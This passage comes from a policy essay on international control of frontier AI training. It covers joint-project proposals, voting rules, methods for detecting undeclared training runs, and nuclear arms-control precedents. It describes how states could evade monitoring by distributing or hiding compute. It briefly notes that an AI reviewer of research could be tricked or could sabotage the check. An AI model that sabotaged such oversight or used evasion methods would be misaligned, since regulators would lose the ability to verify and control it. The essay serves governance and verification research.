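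At an AI safety summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also called for independent evaluation of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. That would combine shared standards with some form of inspection. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of his successor critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*.

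The UN Security Council probably comes closest to having the power to stop a training run. It can issue binding orders when it finds a threat to international peace. In 2006 it demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, but Iran continued. In principle the Council could order South Korea to halt a training run, but the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, could veto any such order against themselves.

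## A joint international project as the only permitted builder

As the only permitted builder, a joint project would judge its own training runs, unlike an international agency that reviews runs by others. Whether to train a successor would be an internal decision, much as it is inside a company today, except that governments would make it.

The members still have to settle where the project's monopoly begins. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty proposal by Tolga Bilge under which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could train models above 2.5 × 10^25. Even the laboratory could therefore not train the successor in the earlier example, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others would instead reserve for an international laboratory any model whose risk exceeds a "tolerable" level.

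### MAGIC and the Island

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed giving a single institution the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do practically any intellectual work people can.) Everyone else would have to keep training runs below 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 by the figure Belfield uses, so no company could have trained it under this rule. Governments would order cloud companies, which already track their customers' computing use, to stop larger runs. They would also withhold AI chips from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical images, could continue as before.

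MAGIC's staff would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to match them with safer designs. They would move on to more capable models only after proving the new designs safe, and would otherwise pause. This amounts to an approval rule for successors, but a very demanding one, since Hausenloy and colleagues concede there is little evidence so far for such designs. They mention a monitoring agency but don't say who would have to accept the proof or how member states would vote.

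The laboratory would be in a neutral country such as Singapore and have no internet connection. Its scientists would do compartmentalized work, undergo background checks and face prison for leaking secrets. A network of fewer than ten laboratories could try more varied approaches but would be harder to secure.

The United States and China could lead the founding, and every other country could join. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results in fields such as medicine. The plan calls for broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the research, so joining would not guarantee a country's scientists a place in the laboratory. The proposal does not address political feasibility, though it suggests that national bans in the United States and a few other countries could come first. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, also want MAGIC to help prevent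 illegal development elsewhere, which means it would help enforce its own monopoly.

The investor Ian Hogarth had described a similar laboratory in April 2023, in the Financial Times essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Experts would try to build God-like AI in a highly secure facility on "the Island", all other attempts would be illegal, and companies could sell the results only once they were provably safe. Hogarth offered this as a thought experiment and gave no rules for membership or voting. At the end of the essay, he also supported turning the existing companies into an organisation like CERN.

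### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he had long hoped that the best scientists would take the final steps to AGI together in an AI equivalent of CERN, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where countries share the cost of accelerators that few could afford alone. Asked about a pause, Hassabis said it was "no use unless the whole world agrees" on at least some minimum standards.

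By July Hassabis was proposing a much more modest plan, under which developers would go on building separately. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that they would share new models with a US-led standards body 30 days before launch, and that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks.

CERN has no monopoly on particle physics, and some proposals that borrow its name don't include a monopoly on AI development either. CFG's *CERN for AI* describes a European project to catch up with the United States and China, which would add a competitor.

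In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, suggests a version closer to MAGIC. Companies and countries would first build highly secure data centres together, then work out how to keep very capable AI safe, and only then pool their computing power and methods to scale it up. Existing developers would continue their own work during the first two stages. That makes the project easier to start, but at the current pace those developers might train several successors before the project took over.

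### Belfield's allied project

Belfield thinks CERN is the wrong model because frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics. He proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, modelled partly on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies get access according to what they contribute. The main computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. Partners would share the costs, which Belfield expects to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

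The project would begin with one training run and decide every year or two whether to fund a larger one. It wouldn't need a legal ban on competitors because chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and eventually perhaps only, to the project. Private developers would get each generation after the project had moved on to the next. This might keep them from doing the largest training runs, but they could still use AI researchers to get more out of older chips.

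Belfield rates the allied project better than private companies or a purely American project on legitimacy, safety and the risk of conflict, but considers it the least feasible of the three. He expects Washington to make the decisions, since it would not accept being outvoted. Allies could object, or withdraw their money, talent and parts of the chip supply chain.

### Shares and votes on the Intelsat model

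The satellite organisation Intelsat gave allies a more formal say. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Members invested in a shared satellite system and received service, a return on their capital and free access to its inventions. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

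Votes depended on expected use, measured by international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the vote and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also required 12.5% from other members, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, this fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it permanently.

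The allies accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the US vote at 40%. Waiting nine years for more influence was reasonable with satellites, but if allies accepted the same arrangement for AI, the project might train many generations of successors before the new terms took effect.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a draft treaty for such a project. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03%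 from the equal half. Other countries and large companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no votes.

Members would share profits in proportion to their investment and could buy frontier chips. A non-member country would be in good standing if it didn't attack members or train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP without permission. In return, it would get limited access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate the country's sovereignty.

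As an exception to the monopoly, members could train models above 10^27 FLOP themselves if the project approved the run and could verify that the model would not be able to automate much AI research. The project would then be licensing its competitors' training runs, and it would have a commercial interest in refusing them.

### Voting on a successor

Suppose the project has finished model A, and its managers want A to design model B with little human input. Forethought's draft requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions, including which company does the work, limits on the values developers give the model, and when to deploy it. Letting a model design its successor is not on that list, and most decisions off the list need only a simple majority, so the United States could approve the plan alone. Allies could argue that using A for research counts as deploying it. They would do better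 to settle the matter beforehand in the project's scaling policy, the safety rules for building more capable models, which also needs a two-thirds vote.

Even a two-thirds rule might not restrain the United States. The result depends on who buys the shares, if only shares with voting rights count towards the total and the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes:

| Who holds the shares | Voting shares | US part of the vote | Can the US reach two thirds alone? |
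|---|---|---|---|
| Only the nine founders so far | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders and countries in good standing; companies buy the other 23% | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders and countries in good standing; other countries buy the other 23% | 100 | 52% | No |

Forethought's summary of the plan adds a second condition, that two thirds of the founders must agree. The United States would then need the support of at least five of its eight partners. The draft treaty text omits this condition, although it may be the allies' most important protection.

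The company that built A would presumably test it, and the project would apply its own scaling policy. Under the draft, an expert committee would decide whether AGI has arrived, but no independent body is assigned to review a successor. Belfield proposes a separate international agency and would let it oversee the allied project, so someone other than the builder could examine the plan.

If the Netherlands lost the vote, it could protest or stop investing. It could also leave, but would lose its trade in AI if it then trained a frontier model without permission. Forethought would give the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically possible, it would also divide the encrypted weights so that six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock them. If any founder could use the switches alone, the Netherlands would have a veto, but using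 it would also shut down the project's harmless work. Half the data centres would be in the United States, which might disable the switches there.

The Netherlands would have no vote in Belfield's project. It could withhold the machines that chipmakers need, which would delay the next cluster but would not stop a training run on chips already installed.

### The risks of a single builder

The greatest advantage of a joint project is that its members would no longer race each other. With a clear lead over everyone else, they could stop to test model A without worrying that another member would finish B first. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Brundage adds that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one developer today. Inspectors would also have fewer legitimate sites to watch, and could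 treat any other frontier run as a violation without judging the research behind it.

But the builder would approve its own work. Governments that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars would want results, and the safety staff might report to the managers who wanted to build B. Boeing employees who certified parts of the 737 MAX were under similar pressure, even though a separate regulator oversaw them. Brundage suggests leaving some decisions to randomly chosen people with no stake in the project, partly because a country with a secret programme could otherwise vote for delays while it caught up. These people would still need expert advice, and the project would employ many of the people able to give it. Independent reviewers with their own budget and the power to stop a run seem a better safeguard. Finke warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single member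 state, so the members would need to appoint the reviewers early.

Pooling research also means one theft could expose all of it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, passed secrets of the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. Belfield notes that several of the other spies were American, so leaving allies out would not have kept the bomb secret. Leaked safety research can also be dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a method for getting the same abilities from a smaller model could make the largest models much more capable.

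Brundage proposes limiting the damage by dividing knowledge among teams, although reviewers would need to see work from different teams. Splitting the encrypted weights would protect model A, but not what its developers know.

Excluded states might start their own project. When the Americans planned Intelsat, European governments considered a rival system but lacked the technology. The Soviet Union launched one, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. A country could accept second-best satellites, but a government that expected a rival's AI to leave it permanently powerless would have much stronger reasons to build its own, steal the project's models or attack its data centres.

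### With China or without it

This danger is the main argument for including China. A project that included both leading powers would remove the most likely outside competitor, and each could see what the other was building. Ryan (2026) makes a related case in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, which argues against Amodei's plan for democracies to coordinate their AI rules. Ryan argues that verification has to reach the places where the risks are, including countries that members don't trust, and that states are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also recommends a deal among all major powers. The deal would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, but neither it nor Ryan's proposal requires a shared laboratory.

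One argument for an allied project is speed. The United States kept the Intelsat talks away from the UN because it feared Soviet delays, and the founders signed within two years of the law that started the process. Forethought also expects a coalition of democracies to demand checks on any one member's power. Belfield considers the espionage risk of including China unacceptable.

Equal membership would also bring back the problem of vetoes. If the project copied the council in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, where both powers must consent, either could stop A from designing B. People who fear AI self-improvement might welcome that, but the same rule could block an urgent change to the project's safety policy. Finke points out that if countries had halted frontier training until a joint project existed, and the project had to include China, China could also gain leverage by refusing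 to join, which would prolong the halt.

Forethought offers a compromise: China could buy shares as an ordinary member, and Taiwan would be left out of the founding group to make this easier. But even if China bought the whole 23%, the founders would have 67% of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision without it. China would probably refuse to give up its own frontier training for a share of the profits and almost no control. Belfield would keep China out and reassure it with inspections and edited safety reports.

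Full Chinese membership would give the project authority over Chinese successor models too, but both governments would have to share the research they most want to protect. They would probably find it easier to keep separate projects and agree on limits for both, but this would end the race only if each could check that the other was complying.

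## Detecting training that was never submitted

A developer that expects a refusal may not apply at all, so an approval rule works only if governments can find undeclared training. Unlike a regulator's sham review, an undeclared run leaves no file to re-examine.

Anthropic treats detection as a lower standard than verification. A government can detect a training run by noticing signs of it, but to verify that a rival has stopped training, it needs evidence that the rival's chips are idle or doing something else. Anthropic expects even detection to be much harder for AI than for other technologies. Training takes place indoors, on chips that can also serve customers, whereas a missile silo is a fixed structure with one purpose.

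*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared training into two tasks. Inspectors have to account for what the chips in known data centres are doing and make sure that nobody is hiding data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

### The size of a hidden run

Suppose 1,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

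1,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 2,592,000 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

That speed is about 40% of an H100's peak, since chips spend part of a training run waiting for data. A thousand chips could therefore reach the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty within a month. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 100,000 chips for the same period. (The earlier figure of 14,000 chips for 100 days assumed peak speed. At 40% of peak, that run would need about 35,000.)

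A site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 megawatts (MW), according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* A cheat could instead use 10,000 chips for ten months, or spread the work over several sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) imagine 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. Each centre would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart expect such distributed training to become practical at a cost that a determined government would accept.

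### Finding hidden chips

The available methods differ in what they show, how much they expose and how soon they could work:

| Method | What it can show | What it exposes | Does it work with present hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | Who bought chips and where they went | Purchases and total computing capacity | Yes, but many existing chips are hard to trace |
| Satellite images and power records | Large data centres | Locations and electricity use | Yes, above about 10 MW |
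| Inspections | Whether declared chips are present and stay there | Layout and equipment | Yes |
| Power meters | Whether activity resembles training | Patterns of use | Probably, but nobody has proved it at a large site |
| Network recorders | What data passed between chips | Potentially code and weights | Not yet |
| Limits on connections between chips | Whether chips could join a large run | Network layout | Probably, within a year |
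| Re-running parts of a computation | Whether a declared run happened as described | Code, data and weights, inside a trusted facility | Not yet |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false declarations | Whatever the person knows | Yes, no special hardware needed |
| National intelligence | Hidden projects and false declarations | Potentially anything, including the spies' own sources | Yes |

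Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips rather than inspect every data centre. Most data centres contain no AI chips, and inspecting all of them would open up sensitive government networks for little benefit. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, so a registry could track each new chip from the factory to its data centre.

The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If those chips matched the speed in the calculation above, a tenth of them could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a month. Inspectors may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch had identified the buildings for only about 15% of the total,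 though it was looking just for large sites.

Epoch looks for hidden data centres by combining land-use maps, gas turbine permits and aerial pictures of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Cooling is the most useful clue. A building with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 MW of power and an unusually large cooling plant for its size. A building with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four below that threshold.

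These results assume that nobody is trying to hide data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government conceals its data centres, outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their 10 MW limit comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed, where the water would cool them and satellites would probably not detect the heat. Power and cooling looked manageable, but maintenance did not, because many common faults in large clusters need someone to replug or clean a part by hand. When Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Building the site would also require pressure vessels and cable-laying ships, which are much easier to spot than the finished data centre. Teague and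 colleagues consider underground or disguised industrial sites more likely.

### Checking known data centres

Physical inspection needs the least new technology. Inspectors would count the chips in a declared data centre and check their serial numbers. They would also install cameras and guard the exits so that nobody could remove any chips. The inspectors would then know where the chips were, but not what the chips were computing.

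A power meter on the building's supply gives a rough indication of whether training is taking place inside. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this pattern and built a detector for it. The detector caught at least 96% of runs that the operator didn't try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each reading lasted five minutes, so one site could produce about three false alarms a day, although inspectors could reduce that by combining readings. Detection was less reliable when the operator tried to hide the training, but the most effective ways of hiding it also made training much less efficient.

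These results come from a model, and Kimpson and colleagues have not tested the detector at a real data centre. Other loads with a similar rhythm can also trigger it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. A meter also cannot show whether the authority approved the training, so it would be most useful at a site whose operator had promised not to train at all.

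Network recorders could reveal more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a cluster's traffic so that inspectors can check it later, but the design is still schematic. Chips could also keep such records, using security features that some already have. However, inspectors would have to trust the manufacturer, and existing features may not withstand tampering by a government with physical access to the chip.

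Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors would divide a data centre's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train one model together. This would require specialised networking equipment, physical inspections and cameras, but only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would not need to see any code.

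These limits leave a serious gap for successor training. At the speed assumed above, one group of 128 chips could still perform about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP in a month, more than enough for many experiments. AI agents could also keep designing the successor under the limits, because they mostly read and write text.

Re-running part of the training is the most thorough check. The developer keeps a log of its code, data and random settings, along with checkpoints from the run. Inspectors pick a short stretch between two checkpoints, repeat the calculation from the first and see whether they arrive at the second. This takes far less computing than the original run.

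The log contains everything a rival would want to steal, so Harack, Trager and colleagues propose in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the calculation be repeated in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. During the original run, the developer would hand over cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that record which data were used without revealing them. The neutral centre could later use these to confirm that the developer had supplied the same data, and would tell the inspectors only whether the run had followed the rules.

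A successful re-run proves that a declared computation took place, but the operator might have trained something else on the remaining chips. Inspectors would have to compare the total computing they had verified with what the site could have done. A site with 100,000 chips can perform about 10^26 FLOP in a month. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would need to account for about 99% of that capacity. Developers often repeat calculations to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give an example in which a declared run of 10^25 FLOP took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An operator could claim to be repeating calculations while using the chips for a hidden run. Accounting is therefore much better at ruling out a second frontier run than a small one.

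### Employees, whistleblowers and spies

Scher and colleagues point out that a secret data centre needs researchers, builders, cooling technicians and hardware suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. They also expect governments to sign a strict agreement only when many people fear advanced AI, and that fear would make whistleblowers more likely to come forward.

A whistleblower programme could offer secure reporting channels, money, and asylum for the whistleblower's family. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a researcher who reports a secret state project to a foreign government takes a much greater risk than an American who reports a bank to the SEC.

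Inspectors could also interview staff, preferably in a neutral country. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview personnel at the facilities they visit. Interviews can reveal contradictions between employees' accounts, but they work poorly if a small, loyal team has agreed on its story. Interviews can also expose research secrets, so both sides would have to agree on the questions.

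Intelligence agencies can act without the permission of the country they are investigating. They may find a hidden site that inspectors would never have asked to see. Early intelligence helped expose undeclared nuclear work in Iran, for example. But an agency may be unable to publish its evidence without endangering an informant, so other governments have to trust its claim.

### What could be ready, and when

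The main reports agree more about the methods than about how far governments could rely on them today. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors' access can often replace missing technology. A government willing to let foreigners count its chips or read its code doesn't have to wait for a secure new device. They expect that, with enough political will, simple versions of many methods would be ready within months and more robust ones within a few years.

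After reviewing the literature and interviewing 18 experts, Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification: security features in chips, network recorders, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. In their view, each layer could eventually verify compliance largely by itself, so a failure in one would not defeat the whole system. The human layers could provide some assurance soon, but states could probably get around the technical ones until researchers have done much more work.

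Harack and colleagues, at Oxford, consider people too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. They judged that rules on data-centre computation could not be verified in 2025 but could be after five years of serious effort, even if distributed training works well and algorithms improve quickly. Devices outside the chips might take only months of concentrated work to build, whereas new features inside the chips would take several years to spread.

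The Oxford team's caution about relying on people seems right for a secret state project, because the government can choose loyal staff and threaten the rest. But an agreement signed in 2027 would have to rely mostly on people, inspections and chip records. Five years of work starting in 2025 would end in 2030, which is too late if Jack Clark's forecast for the end of 2028 is right.

The reports' broad agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share authors. Miles Brundage worked on both the Baker and Oxford reports, and Aaron Scher helped write the Oxford report and his own. The experts cited in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* disagree more widely. Their estimates for hardware-based checks between states ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

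### Combining imperfect methods

No single method has to catch every run. Suppose satellites have a 50% chance of revealing a hidden run, chip records 40% and whistleblowers 30%. These figures are only an illustration. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.79

or 79%. But the methods may well fail together. A government that buries a data centre to hide it from satellites will probably also buy the chips through front companies and vet the staff.

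Suppose that half of all cheats are careless and half are careful. The three methods have a 90, 70 and 55% chance of catching a careless cheat, but only a 10, 10 and 5% chance of catching a careful one. The averages are still 50, 40 and 30%. Together, the methods now catch about 99% of careless cheats and 23% of careful ones, or 61% overall. A rival government would worry most about the 23%, since a state that risks breaking such an agreement is likely to be careful.

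A new detection method helps most when it fails for different reasons than the methods already in use. If a data centre is underground, a second satellite adds little, but an informant inside might reveal it. How likely detection must be to deter a government depends on what that government hopes to gain from the training.

### Watching research done by AI

Even a perfect search for large training runs would miss much of the research behind a successor. Scher's 2026 paper cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

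As long as people do the research, governments can look for secret projects by monitoring researchers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI. AI systems that do research would be easier to copy and harder to find. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 chips could run up to 4,000 agents, each using a model with a trillion active parameters and writing 50 tokens a second. The real number would probably be lower, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train. Still, a site too small for satellites to recognise could run a large number of AI researchers. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but no longer human experts.

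Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research, without deciding which research governments should ban. An authority that approves successor training could use many of the same checks.

Research inside declared companies is the easiest to monitor. An automated reviewer could read all new code and flag forbidden experiments, and another could screen what the company's AI agents read and write. Full-time auditors could also work on site, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Automated review could protect secrets by reporting only possible violations, and monitoring AI agents raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring employees. However, outsiders would have to confirm that the reviewer was given all the work and that nobody had tricked it, and the reviewing model might sabotage the check.

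Some of the other measures are much more intrusive. Companies might have to install monitoring software on researchers' computers or make researchers work in secure rooms without their phones. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Hidden research is easier to catch when someone tries to use it on a large scale. A secret team might invent a better training method on eight chips, but it would probably want a large cluster to build a frontier model with it. If inspectors reviewed the code of every large training run, they could ask where an unfamiliar method came from. An unexplained jump in a model's abilities could also prompt an investigation. Neither check would work if the team had a large hidden cluster. Governments would then again depend on whistleblowers and spies.

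### What rivals accepted in the INF Treaty

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify limits on complex technology, though it notes that such verification systems took decades to build. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991.

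The governments first exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the destruction and could return to listed sites at short notice, at first up to 20 times a year. Each country could also keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. At Votkinsk, the Americans had to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had a similar first stage, so they X-rayed a section of missiles leaving the plant.

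Gorbachev's willingness to accept inspections of this kind was essential, since earlier Soviet leaders had dismissed them as spying. Harack and colleagues add that new ways of checking missiles had made more kinds of agreement possible. Limits on access also mattered. The United States had demanded inspections anywhere, at any time, but backed away from this in 1987 once it considered what Soviet inspectors might see at American sites. Both sides settled for equal access to places on the agreed lists.

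The INF Treaty's inspections at factory gates are probably the best precedent for AI. Inspectors could count chips leaving a factory without learning how to make them. Data centres are harder to inspect. The treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so any that inspectors found after the deadline was a violation, but an approval system allows some training and forbids other training on identical chips. Inspectors would therefore have to look at the computation itself.

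The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, so the United States relied on intelligence when it accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the two governments still disagreed about the evidence when the United States left the treaty in 2019.

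## When states have let others approve strategic programmes

In the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up one class of missiles and let in each other's inspectors, but neither needed the other's permission to build any other missile. The treaty is therefore a weaker precedent for a veto over successor training than it may appear.

A government can accept a fixed limit, accept inspection, or let others approve or refuse individual activities. Civil nuclear power has examples of each. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates accepted a fixed limit by promising the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Most countries let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material, though the inspectors cannot forbid a reactor. Japan needs American consent to reprocess fuel that came from the United States, so the American government can refuse that specific activity.

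Only consent of this last kind matches a veto over training, and it is the hardest to accept. A government can study a fixed limit before signing, but it cannot know what another government will refuse in five years. Even inspection was a large step for many states. Finke calls the control they gave the IAEA unprecedented and attributes it to a strong belief in the danger of nuclear war.

### The American plan of 1946

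The most ambitious attempt to create a consent power came in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. Their answer, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

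The consultants first looked for a workable inspection system, but unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail. Most of the steps in making fuel for power stations are the same as those in making it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. One type of enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Good scientists would not want such dreary work. Inspectors who did no research themselves would fall behind, and could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. An AI agency that never trained models would have the same difficulty with new training methods.

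The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, run every plant that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still build less dangerous reactors, but would submit the designs for approval and lease the fuel. The plan combined a joint project for dangerous work with licences for the rest. It would also make cheating easier to recognise, because any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would be illegal, whatever its purpose.

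Barnard and colleagues also wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries so that none would gain a decisive advantage if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory. Governments could spread a joint AI project's data centres in the same way, though a country that seized one might also get a copy of the model.

The consultants wrongly assumed that the licensed reactors could run on "denatured" fuel that would be useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that such denaturing is not technically possible. But the consultants did expect the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and told the Authority to keep re-examining it. An AI agency would need the same power to re-examine its compute threshold.

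### The dispute over the veto

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chief negotiator, presented a revised plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), kept the Authority but added punishments, including for anyone who ran a dangerous project without a licence. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could normally have vetoed a punishment, but Baruch insisted that there "must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued there would be no time for long debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

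Later events partly support his view. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how Russian support for Syria blocked stronger Security Council action after Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The order of the steps was just as contentious. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working, but a survey of Soviet resources would come at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have learned about Soviet uranium and then abandoned the process without losing much. Baruch's December proposals, which the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko sent home in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (Gromyko, 1946), would have let the UN commission decide when each stage was complete. Ten of the commission's 12 members later voted for the American plan.

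Gromyko had answered Baruch on June 19 with the UN's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Under the Soviet plan, countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months. They would punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would remain. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Gromyko wanted governments to consider enforcement measures only after the ban was in force. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

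The Soviet position shifted, at least on paper. In July Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Stalin's cables to show that in November he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By February 14, 1947, Gromyko was willing to let the control body make some of its decisions by majority vote, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records, Second Year, No. 14, 106th meeting* (1947), though sanctions would still be subject to the veto.

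The American delegate, Warren Austin, replied that the two sides now seemed to be arguing mainly about a point of law. He was too hopeful, because the Soviet Union had offered a fixed limit and then inspection but had not agreed to let an international authority own its plants or license its activities. On March 5 Gromyko said that unlimited control by such an authority would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*.

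### Why the talks collapsed

The UN commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, on December 30, 1946. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could still be blocked by the Soviet Union in the Security Council, and had no real chance after early 1947.

A compromise on the veto would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was strategically worthless, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. According to the Department of Energy, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides in October 1946 that his country wanted to pursue its own policy without outside control. Forty years later, Gromyko concluded that Stalin would never have given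 up his bomb project, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either.

Many American officials thought they had little need to compromise. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) reports a growing belief among them that the United States could keep its nuclear monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need another ten to twenty years to build a bomb. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, less than three years after the vote.

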